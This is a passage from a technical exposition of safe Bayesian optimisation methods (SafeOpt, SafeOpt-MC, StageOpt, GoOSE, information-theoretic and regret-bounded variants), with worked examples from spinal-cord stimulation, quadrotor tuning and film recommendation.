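After its test, option 4 drops out of both groups. It cannot be the best, and even a value of 0.9 would not certify option 5, so measuring option 4 again would not help. At the end, every expander and maximiser has an interval of width 0.4. A user who accepts that accuracy can stop and choose the option with the highest lower bound, which is option 2. Its true value is 1.5, slightly below option 3's 1.6.

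### The reachable set and the theorem

Option 0 is safe, but the run never certified it. To do so, SafeOpt would have to establish that option 1 has a value of at least 1. The true value is 1.2, so an interval of width 0.4 may not be narrow enough. Because measurements are noisy, Sui and colleagues define what is reachable in terms of an accuracy ε. Starting from a set S of safe options, a single step reaches

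R_ε(S) = S together with all x such that f(x′) − ε − L · d(x′, x) ≥ h for some x′ in S

Repeating this step from the seed set until it adds nothing new gives the reachable set R̄_ε(S0). In the example, this set is options 1 to 4 for ε = 0.4. For ε = 0, which means knowing f exactly at every option reached, it also includes option 0. Option 6 is safe but cannot be reached at any accuracy, because the unsafe option 5 lies in between.

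SafeOpt therefore aims for f*_ε, the highest value of f in R̄_ε(S0), rather than the highest value overall. The choice of ε affects this target as well as the precision. With ε = 0.6, SafeOpt could not use option 2 to certify even its nearest neighbours, so the reachable set would contain only the seed and the guarantee would give the user nothing new.

The theorem makes these assumptions:

- f has Lipschitz constant L and RKHS norm at most B.
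- The noise is bounded, and its mean is zero given everything that happened before.
- The seed set is not empty, and every option in it is safe.
- β follows the fixed-function formula of Srinivas and colleagues.

Let x̂_t be the option in S_t with the highest lower bound, and let t* be the smallest positive whole number for which

t* / (β² γ_{t*}) ≥ C · (|R̄_0(S0)| + 1) / ε², with C = 8 / ln(1 + 1/λ)

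Here β is the multiplier in use when SafeOpt chooses test number t*, λ is the noise variance entered into the GP formulas, and |R̄_0(S0)| is the number of options in the reachable set for ε = 0. Then, for any ε > 0 and any δ between 0 and 1, the following two statements hold together with probability at least 1 − δ:

- f(x_t) ≥ h for every test t ≥ 1.
- f(x̂_t) ≥ f*_ε − ε for every t ≥ t*.

The original paper has β where this condition has β², because it defines β and B differently. In the paper, β scales the variance, so the interval is μ ± √β · σ, and B bounds the square of the norm. Here, β multiplies the standard deviation and B bounds the norm itself.

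A suitable t* always exists because, on a finite list of options, γ grows only logarithmically with the number of tests, so the left-hand side eventually exceeds any fixed number. But t* can be very large. For the seven options, with ε = 0.4, δ = 0.01, λ = 0.01 and noise of at most 0.1, the right-hand side is 65 and t* is more than 100 billion tests, even if γ is no larger than the information from testing one option repeatedly. The largest value that the determinant form can take, with B = 3, still gives at least 30,000 tests, whereas the run in the table took four.

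The theorem proves that the search will finish, but t* does not help predict how long it will take. In practice, the user can watch the interval widths, because Sui and colleagues show that x̂_t has the promised quality as soon as no expander or maximiser has an interval wider than ε. SafeOpt never uses ε, so the user can choose ε during the run.

### Why the theorem holds

The proof uses probability only to establish that the bounds hold. The rest of the proof assumes they do, so a single δ covers both statements. Berkenkamp and colleagues give the full proof for several constraints, following the outline of the 2015 proof.

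If x′ is in the safe set S_t, then some x has ℓ_t(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h. Since f(x) ≥ ℓ_t(x) and f(x′) ≥ f(x) − L · d(x, x′), it follows that f(x′) ≥ h, so x′ is safe. Any rule that picks its tests from S_t is equally safe, whether or not it uses expanders and maximisers. *Safe learning-based control via function-based uncertainty quantification* bases its own safety proof on the same observation.

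The selection rule matters for the second statement. During a stage, meaning a period in which the safe set does not change, upper bounds can only fall and lower bounds can only rise, so options can leave the groups of expanders and maximisers but cannot join them. The largest width in the two groups can therefore only shrink.

How fast it shrinks depends on the information gain. The interval at a tested option is at most 2βσ wide, where σ is the standard deviation before the test. A test at an uncertain option also yields a lot of information, and all the tests together cannot yield more than γ, so there cannot be many tests with wide intervals. Adding up the squared widths gives at most Cβ²γ. SafeOpt always tests the widest interval, so after N tests within a stage

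largest width ≤ √(C β² γ / N)

and enough tests will bring it down to ε.

Suppose the widths have shrunk to ε and the safe set is still missing an option x′ that one more step could reach. Then some safe x has f(x) − ε − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h. Its upper bound is at least f(x), so x is an expander and its interval is at most ε wide. Its lower bound is therefore at least f(x) − ε, which is enough to certify x′, so x′ would already be in the safe set, a contradiction. So once the widths have shrunk to ε, either the safe set grows or it already contains all of R̄_ε(S0).

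The safe set gains at least one option each time it grows, and it can never grow beyond R̄_0(S0). This limits the number of stages, which is why the size of R̄_0(S0) appears in t*. Much of the slack in t* also comes from this limit, because the proof allows for the worst case, in which every stage adds a single option and needs the full number of tests.

It remains to show that x̂_t is good enough. The best option in the safe set is always a maximiser, because its upper bound is at least its true value, and no other option's lower bound can exceed that value. Once its interval is at most ε wide, its lower bound is within ε of its true value. The lower bound of x̂_t is at least as high, so f(x̂_t) is also within ε of the best value.

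Sui and colleagues describe a less conservative variant, which certifies an option if its own GP lower bound is at or above h, even when no neighbour's bound certifies it. If the GP interval for option 0 were [0.1, 0.8], this variant would certify it immediately, while the Lipschitz rule would need a better measurement of option 1. The variant can certify options outside R̄_0(S0), since the norm bound rules out some functions that the Lipschitz constant allows. The proof must therefore replace |R̄_0(S0)| + 1 with the total number of options, which makes t* larger. The variant may still do better in practice, and it depends less on the choice of L. The paper notes that one can even drop L and rely on the GP intervals alone.

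### Experiments

Sui and colleagues compared SafeOpt with two other algorithms. GP-UCB, by Srinivas and colleagues, tests whichever option has the highest upper bound μ + βσ, regardless of safety. Safe-UCB uses the same rule but chooses only from the safe set, which it computes as SafeOpt does. Comparing SafeOpt with GP-UCB therefore shows the effect of the safety requirement, and comparing it with Safe-UCB shows what SafeOpt gains by testing expanders.

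In the seven-option example, once option 1 has the interval [0.9, 1.3], Safe-UCB would not test it again if it used the intersected intervals, because the upper bound of option 3 can never fall below 1.6. Option 0 might then never be certified. SafeOpt, if left running, would keep returning to option 1, which is still an expander, until it had certified option 0. This would gain nothing here, because option 0 has a value of only 0.3, but in a larger problem certifying such an option might lead to a much better region.

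The first experiment used functions that matched the model, with 100 drawn at random from a GP with a squared exponential kernel on a 50 × 50 grid. For each function, the algorithms started from 100 random safe options, and each run lasted 100 tests. Regret was the gap between the best reachable value, f*_0, and the best value tested so far. SafeOpt had lower regret than Safe-UCB on average, because Safe-UCB sometimes failed to expand past poor options just above the threshold and got stuck at a local optimum. GP-UCB reached negative regret because it was free to find options better than any in the reachable set, but it also tested a number of unsafe options, which the other two very rarely did.

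In the second experiment, the algorithms had to recommend films without suggesting any the user would dislike. The experiment used the MovieLens-100k data, in which 943 people rated some of 1,682 films. From a training group of users, the researchers computed 20 numbers to describe each film and 20 to describe each user's taste. Multiplying each film number by the matching taste number and adding the products gives the predicted rating. The researchers fitted a normal distribution to the tastes in the training group. For a new user drawn from that distribution, the ratings of all films form a GP, in which films with similar descriptions have strongly correlated ratings. The safety threshold was the mean of all ratings. The algorithms could recommend only films the user had rated, and they received the real rating after each choice.

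Because ratings are whole numbers from 1 to 5, all three algorithms soon found a top-rated film, so regret was not useful for comparing them. The researchers instead measured how much of the reachable set each algorithm explored within 300 tests before its first unsafe recommendation. GP-UCB made an unsafe recommendation much sooner than the other two. When the runs continued after violations, GP-UCB covered nearly all of the reachable set, but the films it recommended had a lower average rating.

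One user's first four recommendations show the difference. The seed was *Return of the Jedi*, which the user had rated 5.

| Algorithm | First four recommendations | Any below the threshold? |
|---|---|---|
| SafeOpt | *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Stargate*, *Star Wars*, *Heavy Metal* | No |
| Safe-UCB | *The Empire Strikes Back*, *Star Wars*, *Star Trek*, *Raiders of the Lost Ark* | No |
| GP-UCB | *Star Wars*, *Men in Black*, *A Close Shave*, *So I Married an Axe Murderer* | Yes, the last |

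Both safe algorithms stayed close to the seed, and SafeOpt reached a slightly larger set of films overall than Safe-UCB.

The third experiment used recordings from rats with spinal cord injuries. Electrodes stimulated the spinal cord, and the researchers measured the resulting activity in the lower limb muscles. Each option specified the positions of the positive and negative electrodes with four numbers. The researchers fitted a squared exponential kernel, with a separate length scale for each number, to data from 351 stimulations with 126 different configurations. GP-UCB soon violated the threshold, while SafeOpt and Safe-UCB safely explored a large part of the reachable set. Average muscle activity was almost the same for the two safe algorithms and clearly higher than for GP-UCB.

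In all three experiments, SafeOpt and Safe-UCB differed greatly from GP-UCB, while the difference between the two was small or visible only on average. Most of the benefit came from the safe set, which both algorithms use. The selection rule matters when an algorithm must cross a poor region to reach a good one, as was sometimes the case with the random functions.

The experiments provide less evidence about the safety theorem. The paper does not report the exact settings, but Fiedler and colleagues infer from its descriptions that the researchers also used a heuristic multiplier here. The proved multiplier would probably have been impractical. With that multiplier and the numbers from the stimulation example, the clinician would have to repeat the test at 100 μA more than 100,000 times before SafeOpt certified 101 μA as safe. The Lipschitz constant for the random functions was also an estimate,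 taken from the slopes of other functions drawn from the same GP, and a new draw can be steeper.

The rat experiment also shows a drawback of using a single function for both reward and safety. Poor configurations are often painful, so the researchers treated low muscle activity as a sign that a configuration was unsafe. A configuration that produced strong muscle activity and strong pain would have counted as both safe and excellent.

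## Choosing the next test when reward and safety are separate functions

If the clinician measures grip and comfort separately, a strong grip no longer counts as evidence that a current is safe. The clinician uses only the GPs for the constraints g_i to decide which settings are safe, so a poor model of grip can lead to a mediocre setting but cannot make an unsafe one look safe. Choosing which safe setting to test next becomes harder, because the basic algorithm picks the widest interval and each setting now has several intervals in different units.

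### A certificate for every constraint

Berkenkamp and colleagues extended SafeOpt to this case in 2016 with SafeOpt-MC, short for "multiple constraints". A setting joins the safe set only when the data certify it for every constraint:

S_t = all x′ such that, for every i, ℓ_t^i(x) − L · d(x, x′) ≥ h_i for some x in S_{t−1}

Different neighbours can certify a setting for different constraints. Suppose setting B is one step from two safe settings, A and C, with L = 1 and both thresholds at 0. A lower bound of 1.2 on comfort at A certifies B for comfort, and a lower bound of 1.3 on a blood pressure score at C certifies B for blood pressure. B is then safe, even if neither A nor C could certify it on both constraints.

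SafeOpt-MC therefore counts a safe option as an expander if its upper bound for at least one constraint would certify something outside the safe set. The rule is generous, since it also admits options that could only repeat a certificate the new setting already has. Maximisers depend on the reward alone. The next test is

x_{t+1} = the x in G_t ∪ M_t whose widest interval, over f and every g_i, is largest

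The guarantee has the same two parts as the original theorem, except that safety now means satisfying every constraint. With n constraints, each test returns n + 1 measurements, and the multiplier after t tests is

β = B + 4R √(γ_{(n+1)t} + 1 + ln(1/δ))

The proof treats the reward and the constraints as one combined function, with an extra input for which of them is being measured. A single δ then covers them all, but B has to bound the combined function's norm. For five unrelated functions of norm 2, that norm is 2√5 ≈ 4.47, so the first term of β more than doubles. The increase is smaller if each function gets its own bounds and a fifth of δ = 0.01. In the stimulation example, this raises the determinant-form multiplier only from 5.72 to 6.13.

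A combined model is more useful when the functions are related. If discomfort and muscle spasm tend to rise together, a kernel that links them lets a measurement of one narrow the interval for the other. Linking grip to comfort is riskier, because if the assumed link is wrong, the reward measurements would introduce errors into the safety certificates.

### Intervals in different units

The table shows a possible state of the search. Neighbouring settings are one step apart, L = 1 and the comfort threshold is 0.

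| Setting | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Certified as safe? | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Comfort | [−0.7, 1.8] | [0.6, 1.5] | [1.4, 1.8] | [1.2, 1.6] | [0.4, 1.8] | [−0.9, 2.0] |
| Grip (newtons) | [0, 11] | [2, 10] | [12, 18] | [15, 20] | [9, 14] | [6, 19] |

Settings 1 and 4 are expanders, because their upper bounds on comfort could certify settings 0 and 5. Settings 2 and 3 are maximisers, because their upper bounds on grip exceed 15, the best lower bound. SafeOpt-MC would test setting 1, because its grip interval, at 8 newtons, is the widest among the four settings. But uncertainty about grip is a poor reason to test setting 1, since its grip is at most 10 newtons and so it cannot be the best. Testing it could only help show whether setting 0 is comfortable.

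Measuring grip in kilonewtons would change which setting SafeOpt-MC tests, even though the patient would be the same. Berkenkamp and colleagues suggest rescaling the data or the interval widths according to how much each function is expected to vary under its model. If the prior standard deviation is 10 newtons for grip and 1 for comfort, the widest scaled interval is 0.9 at setting 1 and 1.4 at setting 4. SafeOpt-MC then tests setting 4, where the main uncertainty is about comfort.

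### Flying a quadrotor without a Lipschitz constant

For their experiments, Berkenkamp and colleagues dropped the Lipschitz constant, which is hard to choose and overlaps with the smoothness assumption in the kernel. Their practical version certifies a setting when the GP's own bounds pass every threshold:

S_t = S_0 together with all x such that μ_t^i(x) − β σ_t^i(x) ≥ h_i for every i

To find expanders, the algorithm updates the GPs as if a test at x had returned its upper bounds, then checks whether any new setting would be certified as safe. This takes much more computation than the Lipschitz rule. The safety proof still holds, but Berkenkamp and colleagues no longer prove that the search will cover the whole reachable set. They also use the latest intervals without intersecting them with earlier ones, so a setting can lose its certification after further tests.

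The algorithm tuned the controller of a small quadrotor, a Parrot AR.Drone 2.0, while overhead cameras tracked its position. Each test was a five-second flight in which the quadrotor had to move one metre sideways. The multiplier was fixed at 2, which roughly limits the risk in each test but not over the whole run. The first controller had two adjustable gains, and its performance score penalised position error, speed, tilt and control effort. The only constraint was that a flight must not score much worse than the initial controller. In 30 flights, the score never fell below this threshold, and the algorithm found a controller with a fast, smooth response.

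The next controller had a time constant and a damping ratio to adjust, and this time performance was measured by tracking error alone. With a constraint only on performance, the algorithm classified time constants as low as 0.3 as safe. Such settings make the quadrotor respond aggressively and amplify measurement noise, and the researchers stopped the experiment after a serious crash. The guarantee covers only the constraints the user specifies, and valid bounds on tracking error could not have prevented this crash because a low tracking error did not mean that the flight was stable.

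The researchers then limited angular velocity to 0.5 radians per second, because high angular velocity is a sign of dangerous oscillation. The manoeuvre is difficult to fly below about 0.4 radians per second, so even good controllers came close to the limit. The algorithm now moved towards higher damping, which allowed a somewhat shorter time constant and better tracking, and it stopped expanding its search before violating the limit.

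In a third task, the quadrotor followed a circle of radius one metre at one metre per second, and all the tested settings respected the limits on angular velocity and tracking error. To reach higher speeds without starting again, the researchers added speed to the model as a context, a variable that affects the outcome but is not chosen by the algorithm. They multiplied the kernel for controller settings by a kernel for speed, so that the model could also use data from slow flights to predict the results of slightly faster ones. At each step they chose the highest speed with at least one certified setting, eventually reaching 1.8 metres per second. The best settings at that speed were less aggressive than at one metre per second. The theory for contexts requires a known safe setting in every context that arises, and if there is none, the algorithm must stop and ask an expert.

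### Expanding first, optimising afterwards

Sui and colleagues avoided comparing grip with comfort altogether in their 2018 algorithm, StageOpt. It first expands the safe set, considering only the constraints, and then optimises the reward within that set. The two selection rules are

Stage one: x_{t+1} = the expander with the widest interval for any constraint

Stage two: x_{t+1} = the x in S_t with the largest μ_t^f(x) + β σ_t^f(x)

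In the table above, stage one would test setting 4, then setting 1 unless the interval at setting 4 was still wide. Stage two would start with setting 3, whose upper bound on grip is 20 newtons. Stage one needs no grip measurements, so the clinician could ask only about comfort during it. If there are several constraints in different units, the widths of their intervals still need rescaling.

Each stage has its own theorem. Both rely on Chowdhury and Gopalan's multiplier and its assumptions.

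- **Expansion.** If the seed settings are safe and each g_i is Lipschitz with a known constant, then with probability at least 1 − δ every test is safe, and after t* tests the safe set contains everything reachable at accuracy ε. Here t* is the smallest number with t* / (β² γ_{nt*}) ≥ C(|R̄_0(S0)| + 1)/ε².
- **Optimisation.** With probability at least 1 − δ, at least one of the next Y tests has a reward within ζ of the best in the safe set from stage one. Here Y is the smallest number with Y / (β² γ_Y) ≥ 32/ζ².

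The second condition rearranges the published one. Its proof bounds the average shortfall over the Y tests, and at least one test must do as well as the average. The theorem does not show which test this is, so the user still has to pick it out from noisy results. For both theorems to hold together with probability 1 − δ, each should use δ/2 in place of δ.

The guarantee allows for far more tests in expansion than in optimisation. If 500 settings are reachable, both accuracies are 0.4 and λ = 1, the right-hand side is about 36,000 for expansion and 200 for optimisation. The difference comes from the number of reachable settings, which appears only in the expansion condition. Real searches usually expand faster than this worst case, but learning the whole safe region may still take most of the tests.

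With several constraints, the expansion theorem has a gap. StageOpt's published rule counts an option as an expander only if it could certify a new setting for all the constraints at once. In the earlier example, A could certify B only for comfort, and C could certify B only for blood pressure, so neither would qualify, and stage one could end without certifying B. The proof treats one constraint at a time and does not cover this case. Berkenkamp and colleagues' definition closes the gap because an expander needs to help certify a new setting for only one constraint. Safety is unaffected, since every test still comes from the safe set.

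Sui and colleagues compared StageOpt with SafeOpt in simulations on random functions over a 25 × 25 grid, using 30 combinations of reward and safety functions, ten starting points for each and 100 tests per run. StageOpt's first stage ended when the safe set had not grown for ten tests, or after 80 tests at most. With either one or three constraints, StageOpt expanded the safe set at least as fast as SafeOpt and found a good option sooner, although the two performed similarly in the simplest setting. The design suited StageOpt because the safety functions had a tenth of the reward's amplitude, which leads a rule that compares unscaled widths to favour the reward.

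### Comparisons in place of ratings

Patients may find it hard to give a setting a score but easy to say which of two settings was better. StageOpt can use such answers for the reward. The usual model assumes that the patient prefers x to x′ with probability

P(x preferred to x′) = 1 / (1 + exp(f(x′) − f(x)))

Two equally good settings give a probability of 0.5, a reward difference of 1 gives 0.73, and a difference of 2 gives 0.88. In the version that Sui and colleagues tested, each answer compares the current setting with the previous one. If the clinician can try several settings in each round, an existing algorithm for learning from comparisons, such as KernelSelfSparring, can replace the stage-two rule.

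Comparisons depend only on differences in f, so adding 10 to every value of f would leave all the probabilities unchanged. The best setting would also stay the same, so this is not a problem when the clinician is looking for it. But comparisons alone cannot show whether a setting meets a safety threshold, because a patient can reliably prefer one setting to another when both are painful. Sui and colleagues therefore kept numerical measurements for the constraints. The expansion theorem still applies to this version, but the optimisation theorem does not, because it assumes noisy measurements of f itself.

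The researchers used this version in the ten-week study with the tetraplegic patient, which ran to 564 trials. StageOpt chose which of the 32 electrodes to use and how to use them, while the researchers searched exhaustively over a narrow range of frequencies and amplitudes. StageOpt tried no unsafe pattern. The physicians were confident that it had reached the whole safe region after 300 to 400 trials, and after about 400 trials a curve fitted to the results rose above the physician's best choice.

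The safety result is encouraging but does not rule out a small risk. Even if each trial had a 0.5% chance of being unsafe, 564 independent trials would all be safe about 6% of the time. The evidence on effectiveness is harder to interpret. The model assumes that the patient's response to stimulation stays constant, but grip may improve over ten weeks of rehabilitation. Without a control, or a repeat of the physician's setting at the end, the study cannot show whether a stronger grip came from a better stimulation pattern or from the patient's recovery.

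### Learning about safety only where it matters

In the table, setting 0 has a grip of at most 11 newtons, while setting 3 has at least 15, so whether setting 0 is comfortable does not affect the final choice. Yet both SafeOpt-MC and StageOpt may test setting 1 to find out. Turchetta, Berkenkamp and Krause (2019), in *Safe Exploration for Interactive Machine Learning*, eliminated such unnecessary tests with an add-on called GoOSE (Goal Oriented Safe Exploration). It takes suggestions from any ordinary optimiser, however unsafe, and checks only whether those suggestions are safe.

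GoOSE keeps two sets. The pessimistic set contains the options that the lower bounds already certify. The optimistic set contains those that safe tests might still certify, assuming that the constraint takes its highest plausible values and that the algorithm can learn it only to accuracy ε. The algorithm then works as follows:

1. The optimiser suggests an option x* from the optimistic set.
2. If x* is in the pessimistic set, the algorithm tests its reward, and the optimiser uses the result for its next suggestion.
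3. Otherwise, the algorithm ranks the uncertified options by how useful they would be as steps towards x*. It takes the highest-ranked one that some safe option might certify, and measures safety at the most uncertain safe option that could do so.
4. It updates both sets and repeats step 3 until x* is certified or drops out of the optimistic set. In the second case, the optimiser makes a new suggestion.

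Suppose the optimiser always suggests the setting with the highest upper bound on grip. In the table, it begins with setting 3, which is already safe and so needs no safety test. If further tests bring the upper bounds at settings 2 and 3 below 19, it suggests setting 5. GoOSE then measures comfort at setting 4, the only safe setting that could certify setting 5. GoOSE never tests setting 1 to find out whether setting 0 is safe, because setting 0 can never have the highest upper bound.

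Step 3 can rank options by any rule, and the choice affects speed but not safety. Turchetta and colleagues connect similar options in a network and give priority to those with the lowest-weight path to x*. With probability at least 1 − δ, every test is safe and the number of safety measurements has an upper bound of the same form as StageOpt's. In the worst case, GoOSE saves no safety measurements, because the optimiser may keep suggesting options until the algorithm has explored the entire region. Once the safety measurements are complete, the optimiser behaves as if it had been given the set of usable options at the start, so any guarantee it has for a fixed set still applies.

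GoOSE uses the accuracy ε to determine when to drop a suggestion, whereas in SafeOpt ε only describes the quality of the result. A large ε saves tests but can exclude a good option if the only safe route to it passes close to the threshold.

Turchetta and colleagues compared GoOSE with SafeOpt and StageOpt on 40 random functions of one variable and ten of two variables. They set β = 3 and used the GP bounds without a Lipschitz constant. GoOSE had a lower average shortfall in reward. Its advantage was larger with two variables, where the safe region has a longer boundary and the other methods run more tests along it.

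For simplicity, these experiments used the same function for reward and safety, which favours GoOSE. The safe options near the boundary then have the lowest rewards, so ignoring them does little harm unless a better option lies beyond the boundary. When the functions are separate, the setting with the strongest grip may be right at the limit of comfort, and the optimiser will keep sending GoOSE to the boundary. GoOSE's advantage also depends on how quickly the reward model can rule settings out. Early in a search, the upper bound on grip is high almost everywhere the clinician has not tested, so nearly every direction looks worth exploring.

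### Choosing tests by the information they give

The methods so far judge how useful a test would be by the width of an interval, which is an indirect measure. A setting can have a wide comfort interval even if testing it would reveal little about whether any other setting is safe. In *Information-Theoretic Safe Exploration with Gaussian Processes*, Bottero, Luis and colleagues (2022) proposed choosing safe tests by how much they reveal about whether other settings are safe. *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization*, published in its final form in 2026, adds a search for the best reward.

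Let p be the probability, under the GP, that an option z is unsafe. The uncertainty about its safety is the entropy

H(z) = −p ln p − (1 − p) ln(1 − p)

which is largest, at ln 2 = 0.693, when p is one half, and falls to zero as the answer becomes certain. A test at x is worth the amount by which it would reduce this entropy on average:

I(x; z) = H(z) − (average of H(z) after a test at x)

The average runs over all the results that the test might give and has no simple formula. The method therefore replaces H(z) with a close approximation that does have one, when the threshold is 0:

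H(z) ≈ ln 2 · exp(−(μ(z)/σ(z))² / (π ln 2))

In the earlier stimulation example, the clinician has measured a comfort of 1.0 at 100 μA. The GP predicts a comfort of 0.60 at 150 μA, with a standard deviation of 0.80, so the probability that 150 μA is unsafe is about 23%, and the entropy of whether it is safe is 0.53. With the usual β = 2, the clinician may test up to 123 μA. Testing at 123 μA would reduce the entropy at 150 μA by 0.29 on average, which is more than half. Repeating the test at 100 μA would reduce it by less than 0.001.

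For the reward, the method uses max-value entropy search, an existing technique that measures how much a test at x would reveal about the highest reward f*:

J(x) = average over f* of [θφ(θ) / (2Φ(θ)) − ln Φ(θ)], where θ = (f* − μ^f(x)) / σ^f(x)

Here φ and Φ are the density and cumulative probability of the standard normal distribution, and the average is over plausible values of f*. If the highest grip is 20 newtons, a setting with a predicted grip of 17.5 and a standard deviation of 1.25 scores 0.08. A setting with a predicted grip of 6 and a standard deviation of 2 scores practically zero, despite its greater uncertainty. The next test is

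x_{t+1} = the x in S_t with the largest value of max{ max_z I(x; z), J(x) }

If these were the only candidates, the clinician would test comfort at 123 μA, because 0.29 is more than 0.08. Both quantities are in the same units of information, so they are directly comparable. But *Information-Theoretic Safe Bayesian Optimization* reports that the comparison works best when reward and safety have similar scales, so the user may need to rescale the data.

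The method needs no list of settings, no separate set of expanders and no Lipschitz constant. It uses the GP bounds to certify settings as safe and keeps certified settings in the safe set. The safety proof covers continuous settings, but the proofs that the search succeeds apply only to a finite list. They show that, with probability at least 1 − δ, the safe set eventually contains the best reachable setting and the uncertainty there falls to any chosen level. For the combined rule, the proof replaces the average over f* with a single value above every predicted reward in the safe set.

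The guaranteed number of tests is even less useful as a forecast than SafeOpt's. It grows exponentially as the required accuracy becomes finer, whereas SafeOpt's grows roughly as 1/ε², apart from the effects of β and γ.

The experiments included 50 pairs of random functions of two variables, with 100 tests per run. The information-based method and SafeOpt performed about equally well, whether reward and safety were the same function or independent. A third method used J(x) alone within the safe set. It performed about as well as the others when the two functions were the same but very badly when they were independent, because nothing in its selection rule favored low-reward settings that might expand the safe set into a better region. A separate rule for expansion therefore matters more when safety is a separate function than in the original SafeOpt experiments, where Safe-UCB did almost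 as well without one.

The information-based method did better than SafeOpt on two kinds of problem. In one, the path to the best option ran through a region barely above the threshold, and SafeOpt crossed it efficiently only with a well-chosen Lipschitz constant. In the other, with four or six variables, measurements were noisier in one half of the space than in the other. SafeOpt tested both halves about equally often because its rule ignores how noisy the next measurement will be, while the information criterion led to more tests in the half where they revealed more. On a simulated pendulum controller, the two methods again performed about the same.

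### Which rule to use

All four methods choose tests from a safe set that depends on the same kind of bounds, so a faulty comfort model would cause errors in all of them. The choice between them therefore depends mainly on the number of tests, the measurements available and the computing time.

SafeOpt-MC suits problems like the quadrotor, with two or three settings to tune and trials that return every measurement at once. It alternates between expansion and optimisation, so a user who has to stop early is likely to have a reasonable setting already. StageOpt is riskier to stop early, because the user may know a lot about which settings are safe but little about which is best.

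That map can be reused if the reward changes. A clinician who expects the patient's goals to change from gripping to reaching could keep the comfort results and repeat only the second stage, as long as comfort has not changed. StageOpt is also the natural choice when the clinician can check safety separately and easily, or when reward feedback comes as comparisons.

GoOSE makes more sense when each trial is expensive and the reward model can exclude much of the space early, for example because there is already data from a simulator or earlier patients. It also lets an engineer keep an optimiser that already works well.

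The information-based method has the strongest case when the settings are continuous, the noise is uneven or nobody can estimate the constraint's slope. Its drawback is the computation needed to choose a test, because it searches over x and z together, which doubles the number of variables and can have many local optima. With more than a few settings, the method restricts each search to a randomly chosen line through the space. On a small grid with uniform noise, its reported results give little reason to prefer it to SafeOpt.

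## What safety costs in trials, reward and reachable options

The guarantees so far mostly concern where a search ends up rather than the reward lost along the way. In the six-setting example, setting 1 gives a grip of at most 10 newtons and setting 3 at least 15. Each time the clinician measures comfort at setting 1, the patient therefore has at least 5 newtons less grip than at setting 3. This loss hardly matters in a short tuning session, but it matters when the trials are themselves the treatment.

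Cumulative regret adds up these losses over T trials:

R_T = Σ_t (f(x*) − f(x_t))

where x* is the best permitted option. An algorithm is called no-regret if the average loss, R_T / T, goes to zero. Without a safety constraint, GP-UCB achieves

R_T ≤ β √(C T γ_T), with C = 8 / ln(1 + 1/λ)

For smooth functions, β and γ grow slowly, so R_T grows only slightly faster than √T, and quadrupling the number of trials roughly halves the average loss. *Improved Regret Bounds for Gaussian Process Upper Confidence Bound in Bayesian Optimization* (Iwazaki, 2025) tightened this result for functions drawn from a known GP, reducing the growth to about √T for sufficiently smooth Matérn kernels and √T · ln T for the squared exponential kernel.

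The proof of such a bound assumes that the algorithm can choose x* in every round. Under a safety constraint, the algorithm cannot choose x* until it has enough data to show that x* is safe, and the trials needed to collect that data may have poor rewards.

### Learning the constraint first

*Regret Bounds for Safe Gaussian Process Bandit Optimization* (Amani, Alizadeh and Thrampoulidis, 2020) gave the first regret bounds for this problem that grow more slowly than T. Its algorithm, SGP-UCB, spends the first T′ trials on random options from the seed set. It then applies the GP-UCB rule to all options whose lower bound on g meets the threshold.

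The length of the first phase depends on how far the best option lies inside the safe region. Suppose that g(x*) ≥ h + ε. If the bounds hold, the predicted mean at x* is at least h + ε − βσ(x*), and the lower bound is at least h + ε − 2βσ(x*). The data therefore certify x* once

σ(x*) ≤ ε / (2β)

and from then on the usual GP-UCB proof applies.

Tests inside the seed set can achieve this only if they are informative about options outside it. If comfort is a straight-line function of amplitude, repeated tests at two weak currents will eventually determine it at every amplitude. But with the squared exponential kernel, repeating the test at 100 μA barely helps predict comfort at 123 μA.

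For linear and polynomial kernels, a long enough first phase is

T′ = 8λβ² / (κε²)

unless this falls below a minimum that does not depend on ε. Here κ measures how well the seed options cover the different ways in which g can vary. It is zero if they miss one completely. With probability at least 1 − 3δ, for large enough T,

R_T ≤ Δ T′ + β √(C T γ_T)

where Δ is a high-probability limit on the difference in reward between any two options. (The paper writes β for what is β² here.)

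With 501 amplitudes, 10,000 trials, λ = δ = 0.01 and κ = 0.1, the first phase takes about 1,200 trials for ε = 0.2 and 4,900 for ε = 0.1. If the best setting lies exactly on the safety boundary, no finite first phase is enough. Amani and colleagues therefore define x* as the best option with a safety margin of at least ε. A smaller ε makes x* a more demanding comparison but requires a longer first phase.

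For a fixed ε, T′ grows only logarithmically with T, so safety hardly affects the long-run growth of regret. The seed set is the bigger obstacle. For the squared exponential kernel, the analysis requires on the order of (d + ln(T/ε))^d seed options, where d is the number of settings. For two settings, 500 trials and ε = 0.01, this is about 160, ignoring constants, but the paper's simulated problems, which had those values, contained only 100 options in total.

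In these simulations, averaged over 30 random problems, SGP-UCB had lower regret than SafeOpt-MC and StageOpt when the seed set was large, but did badly when it was small. Without the first phase, regret grew almost in proportion to the number of trials because the safe set never expanded properly. The simulations ended the first phase when the safe region had stopped growing for 20 trials, or after 100 trials at most, instead of using the theoretical T′.

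### When one setting controls safety

*No-Regret Algorithms for Safe Bayesian Optimization with Monotonicity Constraints* (Losalka and Scarlett, 2024) does not need a rich seed set because it assumes that safety always gets worse as one setting increases. For instance, toxicity rises with the dose in many classes of drugs. In the stimulation example, this setting would be the amplitude s, and comfort would fall as s rises at every pulse width. Zero amplitude is safe at any width, which provides the seed set. The reward can have any shape.

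The algorithm, M-SafeOpt, tracks the highest amplitude certified safe for each pulse width. It tests that amplitude only if a higher one might still be safe and give a better grip than the best grip guaranteed so far. It permanently drops a pulse width once even the most optimistic estimate for it is too low.

Two rates limit how much grip these boundary tests can give up. Suppose grip rises by at most L_f = 0.05 newtons per μA and comfort falls by at least m = 0.01 per μA. At the highest certified amplitude, the lower bound on comfort equals the threshold. If the comfort interval there is 0.4 wide, true comfort is at most 0.4 above the threshold, so the real limit is at most 40 μA higher. Reaching it would add at most 2 newtons of grip. A boundary test can therefore give up a lot of grip only while the estimates of comfort or grip are still uncertain, and the test reduces that uncertainty.

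If the selection rule weights uncertainty about safety by L_f / m, the regret bound is

R_T = O( β_f √(T γ_f) + (L_f / m) β_g √(T γ_g) )

where the subscripts refer to the reward and constraint models. The first term has the same form as the bound for GP-UCB without a constraint, and the second is the price of learning the constraint. Losalka and Scarlett argue that limits on these growth rates are unavoidable in general. If comfort fell very slowly near the threshold, noisy tests could hardly locate the limit, and a steep rise in grip just below it could go unnoticed.

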